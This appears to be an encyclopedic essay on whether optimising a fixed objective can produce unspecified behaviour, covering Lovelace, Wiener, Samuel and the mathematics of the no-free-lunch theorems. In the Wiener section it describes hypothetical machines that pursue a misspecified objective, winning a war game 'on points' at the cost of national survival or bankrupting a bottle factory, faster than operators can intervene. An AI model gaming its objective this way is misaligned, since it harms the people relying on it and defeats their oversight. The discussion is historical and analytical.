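# Whether optimising a fixed objective can yield behaviour its designers did not specify

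## The question, and the argument that machines only return what was put in

Optimisation, in computing, is the automatic search for whatever scores best on a stated measure. An engineer writes down how to score a design, a timetable or the settings of a neural network, and a program then tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score well. The measure usually stays fixed while the search runs.

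Can such a search produce behaviour that those people did not specify? One quick answer is that it obviously can, since people run searches to find things they do not already have. The opposite answer, that it cannot because a computer only carries out its instructions, goes back at least to 1843. Since the 1990s, defenders of this second answer have been able to cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method does better than blind guessing when performance is averaged over all possible problems. This can seem to imply that any success a search has on a particular problem is something its designers put there.

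### Scores, candidates and searches

Suppose a dispatcher must send one van to ten towns, starting at any town and visiting the rest in any order. The *search space* is the set of all candidates, here the 3,628,800 possible orders (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1). An *objective function* is a rule that gives every candidate a score. The dispatcher scores each order by the total distance driven, and lower is better. The objective is *fixed* if the rule does not change during the search. It would not be fixed if, for example, the dispatcher started counting tolls halfway through the search. Researchers in evolutionary computation call the objective a fitness function, and those in reinforcement learning usually call it reward.

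A *search algorithm* is a rule that picks the next candidate to score from the candidates and scores seen so far. For the van, a simple one takes the shortest order found so far, swaps two towns, and measures the result. *Blind search* ignores the scores and picks untried orders at random. It is a convenient baseline because its performance is easy to calculate. If there are N candidates and T of them are good enough, the first draw succeeds with probability T/N, and the average number of draws up to the first success is (N + 1)/(T + 1). If only one route is the shortest and the van can drive it in either direction, T is 2 and blind search needs about 1.2 million draws on average. A computer can manage that, but with thirty towns there are roughly 2.7 × 10³² orders and blind search is hopeless. The swapping rule usually reaches a short route in far fewer trials, and much of the dispute is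 about what explains the difference.

An *evolutionary algorithm* repeatedly makes altered copies of a population of candidates (variation), scores the candidates, and keeps the better scorers as parents for the next round (selection). For the van, it might start with a hundred orders for visiting the towns, copy each one with two towns swapped at random, measure all two hundred routes and keep the shortest hundred.

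When developers train a machine-learning system, the candidates are settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Gradient descent* calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The new weights are w − η∇L(w), where w is the old weights, L is the error, ∇L is its slope and η is the size of the step. A spam filter trained this way adjusts its weights after each batch of labelled emails so that it mislabels fewer of them. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded high rewards. A checkers program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss comes to favour moves that tended to lead to wins.

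Unlike the search for the van's route, which ends in a list of towns, the search for a checkers player ends in a way of choosing moves, including in positions that never came up during the search.

### Three senses of "specified"

The dispatcher's program returns a route twelve kilometres shorter than the one her drivers have used for years. It is shorter because it crosses a ford, which the map data list as an ordinary road. Did she specify that crossing?

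She did not specify the trip in the sense of *foreseeing* or *intending* it, since she never predicted it and she wanted the parcels to arrive dry. But the trip was *entailed* by the objective, the search algorithm and the environment (here, the map), whether or not anyone knew it.

Other cases also satisfy some of these senses but not others. If the program had found a sound bridge that all the drivers had forgotten, the route would have been unforeseen but just what she wanted. If a driver had warned her about the ford, and she had run the program anyway because she had no time to correct the map, she would have foreseen a route that she did not want. Entailment holds in all these cases because it does not depend on what anyone foresees or wants.

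The question of whether optimisation can yield unspecified behaviour has at least three answers, depending on whether "unspecified" means unforeseen, not entailed by the program and its inputs, or unintended. Optimisation can clearly yield unforeseen behaviour, since a dispatcher who could predict the best order would not need the program. Almost as clearly, it cannot yield behaviour that the program and its inputs do not entail, because the same program run on the same map with the same random numbers produces the same route. Whether it yields unintended behaviour is an empirical question that depends on how well the objective matches what people want, and on what a search does where it fails to match. People who argue about machine originality often talk past each other on this point, with one side correctly pointing to the surprise and the other, also correctly, to the determinism.

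### Lovelace's note

Charles Babbage designed but never completed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, an officer of the military engineers in Turin, published a description of the machine in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated his description into English and added long notes of her own. The translation came out in London in 1843, in the third volume of Richard Taylor's *Scientific Memoirs*, as the Lovelace scholar Toole records.

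Lovelace opens the last of the notes by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. It can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any analytical truth, and its purpose is to help people use what they already know. Alan Turing made her remark famous when he replied to it in 1950.

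The rest of Lovelace's notes show that she thought the engine could surprise people. In the note just before, she insisted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, as long as the series of operations was known. Her example was the motion of the Moon, which human calculators had handled badly. Of about 295 coefficients that several astronomers had computed, only 101 agreed exactly in sign and amount, and fourteen disagreed even in sign. The engine would remove the errors of arithmetic. She also imagined people making up mathematical laws at random and setting the engine to work on them, to get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", although she doubted that this would be more than a philosophical amusement.

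She denied, then, that the engine could take a step that nobody had ordered. That is a claim about procedures, and it is closest to the entailed sense. A search algorithm is also a procedure that somebody ordered, so her remark applies to it. But the remark does not address whether a person who orders a search has also ordered what the search finds. She had little reason to ask, given the programs she described for the engine. Her main worked example computes the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in mathematics, by fixed steps from a known formula.

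### Wiener's attack on the thesis

By the late 1950s some game-playing machines could adjust their own play. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), lectured about them in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do get past some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. He wholly rejected the view, which he ascribed to the man in the street, that machines cannot be original and that nothing comes out of them that has not been put in. People often took this view to mean that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who could change its course at any time.

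His evidence was game playing, particularly the checkers machines at IBM. In the simplest kind of game machine, the programmer gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The machine adds up the weighted values for each legal move and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent soon finds such a machine rigid. A learning machine stops playing from time to time, reviews the record of earlier games, and works out which weighting would have corresponded best to games won rather than lost. It then plays on with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. This is optimisation in the sense above, with the weightings as the candidates and the match with the record of wins as the score.

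Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of training, the checkers machine could beat the man who had programmed it, though it remained clumsy in the endgame, where it kept using a strategy suited to a crowded board. Although the list of factors it could consider stayed fixed, he wrote that its tactics might be quite unforeseen, and that people who had played it found originality even in the detailed weighting of its strategy.

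Wiener then conceded that people may well be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could not understand "sooner or later". But they may not understand it in time. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver has reacted. He compared an operator who has a working off-switch but doesn't know when to use it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but carry no message about where his limbs are, so that he cannot stand up. Wiener therefore accepted something close to entailment but denied that it gives anybody control.

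The more famous part of the article is about intention. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, because fighting enough of them would leave no one alive. The programmers would have to use a war game with rules for who wins. If those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may well arrive at a policy that secures "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices national survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener added the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

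Of Wiener's examples, only the checkers machine was real. The war game and the bottle factory were thought experiments, and they serve a different purpose in his argument. The checkers machine is meant to show that a machine can produce something nobody put into it. The bottle factory's owner is ruined because he gets exactly what he put in. Wiener's most memorable warning therefore relies on something very like the thesis he attacked in his opening.

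### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the company's checkers program, which the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes as apparently the world's first self-learning program. Wiener wrote that the machine had learned to beat its programmer, who was almost certainly Samuel. Samuel did not agree that it had escaped his control.

Samuel's answer appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of it. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* shows that the full sentence included the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified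 in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's argument depends mostly on the clause about subsidiary intentions. He knew that his program settled on weightings he had not chosen, but he could still count them as his because he had supplied both the aim of winning and the rule for revising the weights. His claim was about where a machine's intentions come from, so a programmer's surprise is not evidence against it. The claim also does not help Wiener's factory owner. The aim of making more bottles derives from the owner's instructions by rules he approved, so by Samuel's test it is the owner's intention, even though pursuing it has bankrupted him.

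In the closing alternative, Samuel also assumed that new intentions come only from the human will. A reader who thinks that human choices have mechanical causes too will not be very persuaded by the claim that the only other option is magic.

Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as neither a myth nor a threat to man. Almost twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper that Wiener had written in the early 1950s, before his warnings. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed and complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Wiener had said in the paper that the dangers of the machine came from the human stupidity and shortcomings it embodied, not from any independent will. In a second draft of the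 comments, dated a day later, Samuel (1981) wrote that this conclusion was still valid and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". By then the quarrel was more about who should answer for what machines did than about what they might do. Samuel could accept that a badly instructed machine might do harm and still blame whoever had instructed it.

### The argument in four premises

Samuel gave no proof that nothing comes out which has not been put in. He appealed to how programs work. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to offer the missing proof, at least for programs that search, and one can set out the resulting argument like this:

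1. Averaged over all objective functions, no search algorithm beats blind search.
2. So an algorithm that does better than blind search on a given objective embodies information about that objective.
3. That information came from the designers.
4. Whoever supplies the information has thereby specified the behaviour that the search finds.

Conclusion: optimising a fixed objective yields only behaviour that its designers specified.

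Premise 1 covers every possible way of assigning lengths to the van's 3,628,800 orders, including countless ones in which similar orders have unrelated lengths. Across all of them, swapping two towns in a good order is no better than drawing a new order at random. On a real map swapping does much better, and by premise 2 this is because the swapping rule suits the map. Two orders that differ by one swap share most of their roads, so their lengths tend to be close. By premise 3, the rule suits the map because the programmer knew this and chose the rule accordingly. By premise 4, the people behind the program therefore specified the resulting route, including the ford.

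The premises are different kinds of claims. Premise 1 is mathematical, and premise 2 is an interpretation of it. Premise 3 is a historical claim about how the information got into the program. Premise 4 depends on what counts as specifying something.

This argument is a reconstruction. Samuel wrote some three decades before the theorems, so he could not have used premises 1 and 2. He held the conclusion, and his remarks about derived intentions commit him to something like premises 3 and 4. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, developed the modern half together as part of the case for intelligent design in biology. They accept premises 1 and 2, and they measure the information in premise 2 as "active information", which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a given search is than blind search to hit a given target. They also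 hold a version of premise 3, on which the information in a successful computer search traces back to its programmers. Dembski hardly needs premise 4, because his case about biology requires only that the information have an intelligent source, which need not have had each result in mind. Marks comes closer to premise 4, since he has also argued that computer programs cannot be creative, even when their output surprises their programmers.

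The word "specified" in the conclusion could still mean entailed, foreseen or intended. If it means entailed, the conclusion is hardly controversial and needs no theorem to support it. If it means foreseen, even Samuel would have had to reject the conclusion, because his own program beat him at checkers. The conclusion is a substantial claim only if "specified" means intended, or at least something stronger than entailed, such that the designers contributed enough for the behaviour to count as theirs.

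## The no-free-lunch theorem for search and the problems it covers

The first premise of the no-free-lunch argument is that no search algorithm beats blind search on average over all objective functions. This is a proven theorem, so the open question is which searches and problems it covers.

David Wolpert and William Macready first set out the no-free-lunch theorem for search in a 1995 technical report, when some researchers hoped that evolutionary algorithms would work well on nearly every problem. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) redraws a picture of this hope from David Goldberg's 1989 textbook. It shows a specialised method excelling on its own kind of problem and a "robust" method, such as a genetic algorithm, beating random search on every kind. If "every" means every possible objective function, the theorem shows that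 no such robust method exists. McDermott compares the theorem to the proof in physics that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

### What Wolpert and Macready proved

The published version, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), starts from a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. There are |Y|^|X| different objective functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. Requiring the sets to be finite is a minor restriction, because a digital computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits.

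If the dispatcher rounds lengths to whole kilometres and no route is longer than 1,000 km, there are 1,000^3,628,800 possible functions assigning lengths to the orders in which her van can visit the ten towns, a number with almost eleven million digits. Hardly any of these functions come from a map, because ten towns have only 45 distances between pairs, so maps can produce at most 1,000^45, or 10^135, of them. The theorem averages over all the functions with equal weight, including those that no map could produce.

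The theorem also requires that a search algorithm never score the same candidate twice. Many real programs do, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. A programmer can always prevent repeats by keeping a record of scored candidates. If repeats are counted, a program that keeps returning to old candidates can do worse on average than blind search because it wastes evaluations.

Finally, performance has to depend only on the sequence of scores. It can be measured by the best score among the first thousand candidates, or by the number of candidates scored before the first one under 200 km, but not by running time. The theorem also leaves out methods that use more than the scores of complete candidates. Branch and bound, for example, discards all routes that share the same first legs once those legs are longer than the best complete route found so far. Gradient descent, which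 most of today's machine learning relies on, is also outside the theorem as stated, because it uses the slope of the error as well as its value. A separate no-free-lunch theorem deals with learning.

Under these conditions, take any two algorithms A₁ and A₂, any number m of candidates to score, and any sequence d of m scores. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, A₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, A₂),

where each sum runs over all objective functions f, and P(d | f, m, A) is the probability that algorithm A produces exactly the scores d when it runs on f for m steps. In other words, every algorithm produces each sequence of scores equally often across the functions. Since performance depends only on the scores, every algorithm also has the same average performance. The result holds for algorithms that make random choices, and Wolpert and Macready prove a version for objectives that change during the search. It can fail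 in co-evolution, where candidates get their scores from contests with one another.

An odd consequence is that, averaged over all functions, hill descending (always moving to the worst neighbour) finds high scores as fast as hill climbing (always moving to the best).

It also follows that a search which beats blind search on some functions must lose to it on others by the same total. But McDermott points out that most functions have effectively no structure, so every search performs about as well as blind search on them, and that both helpful and misleading functions are rare. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) notes that one algorithm can beat another by some margin on certain functions without ever losing to it by that margin. The first algorithm must then lose by smaller amounts on more functions.

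### Häggström's proof

The proof in the 1997 paper takes up an appendix. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, found a much shorter one while criticising Dembski's use of the theorem in biology. Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, begins by observing that averaging a search's performance over all functions with equal weight is the same as drawing one function at random, with every function equally likely, and calculating the search's expected performance on it.

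Drawing a whole function this way is the same as rolling a fair die separately for each candidate. Suppose there are n candidates and k possible scores. With a k-sided die, the probability of any particular list of n scores is the product of n factors of 1/k, or 1/kⁿ. There are kⁿ functions, so each also has probability 1/kⁿ in the lottery.

Suppose a search has scored some candidates and is about to score another. Whichever one it picks, the score comes from a fresh roll of the die, so it is equally likely to be any of the k values, regardless of the earlier scores. This holds at every step, so any search produces a run of independent fair rolls, whatever its rule for choosing candidates. Two runs of fair rolls have the same distribution, which completes the proof.

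Häggström then observes that the rolls need not be fair, or even independent. They need only be exchangeable, meaning that reshuffling the scores among the candidates never makes a function more or less likely. His example is a well-shuffled deck spread face down. Someone who wants to find the ace of spades by turning over as few cards as possible may go from left to right, start in the middle, or choose each card according to the last one, and none of these procedures is better than another. Turning over a card other than the ace raises the probability of each remaining card being the ace by the same amount, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

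The average number of cards turned is 26.5 under every procedure. The formula for blind search gives this average as (N + 1)/(T + 1), with N = 52 cards and T = 1 ace. When the theorem's conditions hold, the formula applies to every search. If someone randomly reassigned the lengths among the dispatcher's routes, her swapping rule would need 1.2 million trials on average to find one of the two shortest, the same as blind search.

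Häggström thinks the card example contains nearly all there is to the theorem, and he dismisses the comparison that two engineers, Ho and Pepyne, drew between it and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. His proof shows why all search methods perform equally well on average. If the scores so far give no information about the scores still to come, no method can use them to improve its search.

### Three candidates and two scores

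A case with three candidates, a, b and c, and two scores, 0 and 1, is small enough to check by hand. There are 2³ = 8 objective functions. Suppose the aim is to find a candidate that scores 1 within two tries, and compare a search that tries a then b with one that tries a then c.

| Scores of a, b, c | Does "a, then b" find a 1? | Does "a, then c" find a 1? | Do the scores never fall from a to c? |
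|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

Each search succeeds on 6 of the 8 functions. A search that looks at a, then at b if a scored 0 or at c if a scored 1, also succeeds on 6, so reacting to the scores does not help. All three searches produce each of the score sequences 0-0, 0-1, 1-0 and 1-1 on exactly two functions, which is the equality stated in the theorem.

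The tie breaks if we count only the four functions whose scores never fall from a to c. On these, "a, then b" succeeds on 2 and "a, then c" on 3. Blind search, which picks two of the three candidates at random, falls between them, succeeding on 2⅔ on average. On the other four functions the ranking reverses, with "a, then b" succeeding on all 4 and "a, then c" on 3.

The order "a, then c" does better on the rising functions because c is the best place to look when scores never fall, but it is not a better search in general.

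In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) ran a similar exercise with four candidates, 16 functions and all 24 fixed orders, but looked for a 0. Every order finds its first 0 on the first look for eight functions, on the second for four, on the third for two and on the fourth for one. The remaining function has no 0. Sroka's results on the full set agreed with the theorem. When he built new test sets by adding and subtracting the original functions, some orders did consistently better than others. All 24 orders are fixed regardless of the scores found, so the exercise illustrates how the choice of test functions can favour a search, but it is no evidence about how adaptive searches perform.

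### Which sets of functions the theorem covers

The theorem also holds for some sets much smaller than the set of all possible functions, so the early critics' objection that nobody wants to optimise all possible functions is not quite enough to escape it. These smaller sets are *closed under permutation*, which means that if a set contains a function, it also contains every function made by reshuffling the same scores among the candidates. The set made up of (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) is closed. The set of four functions whose scores never fall is not closed, because it contains (0, 0, 1) but not (0, 1, 0).

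Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, for a set of equally weighted functions, all search algorithms perform equally by every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The "if" half holds because every arrangement of a given collection of scores is equally likely in a closed set, as in Häggström's shuffled deck of cards. The "only if" half matters more for the no-free-lunch argument, because it means that for every other such set, some algorithms perform differently by at least one measure.

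Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give a formula for how rare. They sort the functions into groups, putting two functions together if each score occurs equally often in both. With three candidates and two scores there are four groups, for functions with no 1s, one 1, two 1s and three 1s. Reshuffling turns any member of a group into any other but never leads out of the group, so a closed set must consist of whole groups. The number of groups is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|), and the share of non-empty sets that are closed is therefore

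(2^C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1).

With three candidates and two scores, the fraction of sets that are closed is (2⁴ − 1)/(2⁸ − 1), or 15 of 255. With four candidates it is 31 of 65,535, about one in two thousand. With ten candidates it is 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

McDermott, following an earlier point by Whitley and Watson, thinks it is faulty to infer from the count that the theorem almost never applies in practice. If someone drew sets at random, any particular set would have a tiny chance of coming up, including the set of problems people really face, but nobody draws problems at random. The dispatcher's problems come from roads, so she needs to know whether functions that come from roads form a closed set, and she cannot learn that from the count.

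Shortest-route problems do not form a set closed under reshuffling, meaning that reassigning the lengths among the routes does not always give another problem in the set. On a map where the distance between two towns is the same in both directions, a route and its reverse always have the same length. A reshuffle can give them different lengths, which no such map allows.

McDermott has an example that works even if an order and its reverse count as the same candidate. In a round trip through six towns, the shortest trip visits them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and has length 6. The longest trip has length 32, and six trips that differ from the shortest by exchanging two successive towns each have length 8. McDermott uses simultaneous equations to argue that if the lengths of the shortest and longest trips are exchanged and the others left alone, no table of distances fits the result. If no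 distance is negative, a sum is enough to show this. The originally shortest trip now has length 32. Exchanging two successive towns keeps four of its six roads, and each of those six roads appears in four of the six altered trips. The altered trips must therefore total at least 4 × 32 = 128, but their lengths add up to only 6 × 8 = 48.

McDermott finds that some researchers have missed this because they confuse renaming the towns on a map with rearranging the route lengths among the possible orders of visiting them. Renaming the towns always gives another map, but with ten towns it can rearrange the lengths in at most 3,628,800 ways. Closure would require every possible rearrangement of the 3,628,800 lengths, which is far more.

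Igel and Toussaint describe more general features that keep a set from being closed, and most of them depend on a notion of which candidates are neighbours. For the van, two orders might be neighbours if they differ by one swap. If every function in the set forbids the very best and very worst candidates from being neighbours, reshuffling can put them side by side, so the set is not closed. The same goes for a set in which no function is as jagged as its scores would allow, with the largest possible number of local optima (candidates that beat all their neighbours). McDermott adds locality, which holds when neighbours have more similar scores on average than randomly chosen pairs:

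E|f(x) − f(N(x))| < E|f(x) − f(y)|.

Here E is the average, x and y are random candidates, and N(x) is a neighbour of x. The swapping rule exploits the locality of real maps.

*Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) deals with objectives that add up terms, each of which depends on only two variables. The length of a route has a similar form, since each leg depends on two towns. The paper proves that the set of these objectives is not closed under permutation, but describes this result as rather weak, because a lack of closure implies only that some two algorithms differ by some measure of performance. Neither need be an algorithm that anyone uses, and the result does not show which is better.

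Two particular algorithms can also tie on a set that is not closed. On the set containing only (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), for example, "a, then b" and "a, then c" each succeed once, while "b, then c" succeeds both times. Whitley and Rowe generalised this in a "focused" theorem. As McDermott describes it, for any chosen group of algorithms there is a set of functions, sometimes much smaller than a closed set, on which they all perform equally. He knows of no example in which such a set consisted of problems that people care about.

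### Unequal weights and simple functions

So far every function in the set has counted equally, but real problems do not turn up equally often. Igel and Toussaint's main result extends the theorem to cases where some functions are more likely than others to be the one searched. All algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that are reshuffles of each other have the same probability. Functions that are not reshuffles of each other can have different probabilities.

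In the three-candidate case, suppose that (0, 0, 0) has probability 40%, each function with one 1 has 10%, each with two 1s has 5%, and (1, 1, 1) has 15%. These weights are far from uniform, but "a, then b" and "a, then c" both succeed half the time. If (0, 0, 1) rises to 15% and (0, 1, 0) falls to 5%, the success rates become 45% and 55%. Igel and Toussaint prove the "only if" half in much the same way. They take two functions that are reshufflings of each other but have different probabilities, and choose a fixed search order for each so that both produce the same scores. They then measure performance by whether a search produces exactly those scores.

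They add that a randomly chosen set of weights has probability zero of meeting their condition. McDermott's objection to the count of closed sets applies here too, since nobody chooses the weights at random either.

A more promising way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to argue that the objectives people optimise are simple. A computer has to evaluate them in a reasonable time, and a programmer has to be able to write them down. The vast majority of functions have no description shorter than the full table of their scores, so nobody will ever ask a computer to optimise them. If we consider only functions with short descriptions, perhaps one search could be good at all of them.

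Droste, Jansen and Wegener published the "almost no free lunch" theorem in 2002. As McDermott explains it, for every function on which a given search beats random search, there is another of similar complexity on which random search beats it. He illustrates this with a trap, made by taking a function that a hill climber handles well and swapping the scores of its best and worst candidates. The new function is hardly more complicated, because it can be described as the old one with a single swap. But a hill climber will move towards good scores and so away from the new best candidate, which sits among the worst ones.

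This result is weaker than the original theorem. It shows that simplicity alone cannot guarantee that a search will work, without showing that all searches have the same average performance over simple functions.

With the trap in place, the dispatcher will fail if she insists on the single shortest route. If she only wants a short one, her swapping rule will probably still find a route close to the old best, since the trap changes only two scores out of millions. She may also never meet a function with such a trap. McDermott's six-town example is a trap of exactly this kind, and no map produces it. He takes some comfort from how contrived such functions look, but accepts that the results can still apply to functions with short descriptions or short running times.

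### The inner-product formula

Wolpert has long maintained that the uniform average is a tool for studying search, and that people who attack it as unrealistic miss the more important result behind it. That result is a formula for how well any search performs under any weighting of functions. The probability that algorithm A reaches a performance level φ after m looks is

P(φ | A, m) = Σ P(f) · D(f),

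where the sum runs over all objective functions. P(f) is again the probability of meeting f, and D(f) is the probability that A reaches φ after m looks at f. If the algorithm makes no random choices, D(f) is always 0 or 1. Mathematicians call this kind of sum an inner product: it multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. One of these lists depends only on the algorithm, and the other only on the world in which it runs.

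For the three-candidate case, with the functions in the order of the table and success within two looks as φ, the lists of D(f) are

"a, then b": 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

"a, then c": 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

If P(f) is 1/8 for every function, both sums are 6/8. If P(f) is 1/4 for the four functions whose scores never decrease and 0 for the rest, the sums are 1/2 and 3/4. The no-free-lunch theorem amounts to the fact that every algorithm's list has the same total. Algorithms differ in where their 1s fall, and a search does well when its 1s fall on the functions that are likely to come up. Wolpert describes such a search as "aligned" with P(f).

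Wolpert uses the formula against critics who say the theorem is irrelevant because real problems are not uniformly distributed. One of them, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has called the theorem a myth with little practical implication, since people hardly ever want to find the highest point of random noise. Wolpert agrees that the real distribution is not uniform, but replies that this fact by itself "does not invalidate" anything and does not help in choosing an algorithm.

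Suppose someone learns only that the functions have structure, in that scores never fall along some ordering of the three candidates a, b and c. If the ordering is a, b, c, then "a, then c" is the better search, but if it is a, c, b, then "a, then b" is better by the same margin. Knowing that there is an ordering does not help until one knows which it is. Wolpert proves more generally that all algorithms also perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over functions. The 1997 paper already stated that the structure of the problem "must be known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm" to justify that choice.

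McDermott disputes the word "known", arguing that an algorithm "will perform as well as it performs, no matter what the user knows ...". He adds that many people get good results from standard methods without being able to say what structure their problems have. He also doubts that an algorithm must specialise in one field to succeed. Problems from routing, engineering and scheduling could all share features such as locality, and a single algorithm could then beat blind search on all of them and do worse only on functions that nobody cares about.

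McDermott is plainly right about performance. "a, then c" succeeds on three of the four rising functions even if someone chose it by tossing a coin. Wolpert's reply instead concerns what gives anyone grounds to expect success beforehand. Wolpert and Macready themselves allowed for luck, writing that without built-in knowledge, effective optimisation depends on a "fortuitous matching" between the algorithm and the problem.

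This gives the second premise of the no-free-lunch argument a defensible reading. A search that beats blind search on a given problem does match that problem, and the match can be called information. But the formula has no term for the source of the match, so the same match gives the same performance whether it came from a programmer's insight, trial and error or chance.

### What the theorem compares

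The theorem concerns how the scores that one search collects compare, on average, with those that another collects. The candidates serve only as labels, so Häggström's proof would hold unchanged whether they were cards, routes or computer programs.

Suppose a, b and c score 0, 1 and 1. A search that tries a, then b returns b, and a search that tries a, then c returns c. The two searches have done equally well by any measure that the theorem allows. If b is a route over a bridge that the drivers know and c is a route through a ford, the dispatcher will care a great deal which one she gets, and she may have foreseen only one of them. That difference doesn't affect the theorem's comparison, because both routes have the same score.

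A search can also return something unexpected without doing better than blind search. With ten towns, the dispatcher's computer could try random routes until it found the one through the ford. It would use no information about the map except the length of each route it tried, and the result would surprise her just as much.

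## Whether designers supply the information a search uses

A search that beats blind search on some problem must suit that problem. The second premise of the no-free-lunch argument is that this fit counts as "information", and the third is that the information came from the designers. William Dembski and Robert Marks have given the most developed defence of the third premise. They first measure the fit in bits, then ask how hard it would be to obtain.

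### Measuring the advantage in bits

Dembski and Marks's 2009 paper *Conservation of Information in Search* defines three measures. If a blind search hits the target with probability p, the *endogenous information* is −log₂ p, which measures how hard the problem is without help. If the search under study hits the target with probability q, the *exogenous information* is −log₂ q, which measures the difficulty that remains. The *active information* is the difference between the two, log₂(q/p).

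Suppose a prize lies in one of 1,024 closed boxes and a player may open only one. Blind search succeeds with probability 1/1024, or 2⁻¹⁰, so the endogenous information is 10 bits. If a hint raises the probability to 1/4, as it would by narrowing the choice to four boxes, the exogenous information is 2 bits. The hint's contribution, called the active information, is the difference of 8 bits.

Dembski (2006) calls the same quantity "added information" in an earlier paper, *The Conservation of Information*, and notes that it can be negative. A hint that lowered the player's chance to 1/2048 would contribute −1 bit. He also shows that extra looks count as information. A blind player who may open 256 boxes has a one in four chance of success, the same as the player with the hint, so the extra looks add 8 bits. Dembski therefore gives both searches the same number of looks when comparing them.

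The figure also covers only one target. If the prize box now has a probability of 1/4, the other 1,023 boxes share the remaining 3/4, and their average chance drops from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,364. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, propose a version of the measure that counts gains and losses over the whole search space.

These definitions make premise 2 true almost by stipulation, because any search that does better than blind search has positive active information. Active information measures that advantage, not whether anyone knew anything.

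### The search for a search

Dembski asks where the advantage comes from. He imagines treasure buried on an island too large to dig up at random. A map with the right spot marked makes the search easy, but many more conceivable maps mark the wrong spot. Finding the right map is therefore a search too, and Dembski and Marks, who developed the idea in *The Search for a Search* (2010), claim that it is at least as hard as finding the treasure.

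The core of the theorem has a short proof. With one box to open, a search is a list of 1,024 probabilities, one for each box, that add up to 1. Shifting the list round one place at a time gives 1,024 versions, including the original. Across these versions, the prize box receives each probability on the list exactly once, so its chances add up to 1 and average 1/1024, the same as blind search. This average also holds for any collection of searches that treats all the boxes alike, because such a collection consists of sets of shifted versions.

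Now let r be the fraction of searches in the collection that reach a success probability of at least q. Even if all the other searches always fail, the average is at least r × q. Since the average is p,

r × q ≤ p, and so r ≤ p/q.

With p = 1/1024 and q = 1/4, at most one search in 256 is as good as the player's hint, so the chance of drawing one at random is at most 1/256. −log₂(1/256) is 8 bits, the same as the active information. The step from the average to the fraction is Markov's inequality.

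The bound can be met exactly. If the boxes are divided into 256 groups of four and each of 256 searches opens a random box in its own group, one search finds the prize a quarter of the time and the others never do. Picking one of these searches at random and running it finds the prize with probability 1/256 × 1/4, which is again 1/1024. In most collections, fewer than one search in 256 is this good, so finding one takes more than 8 bits of information.

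Dembski then applies the same argument to how the good search was found. If a better way of choosing searches explains it, that way of choosing also needs an explanation, and he argues that the information required never decreases with each step back. He calls this result conservation of information.

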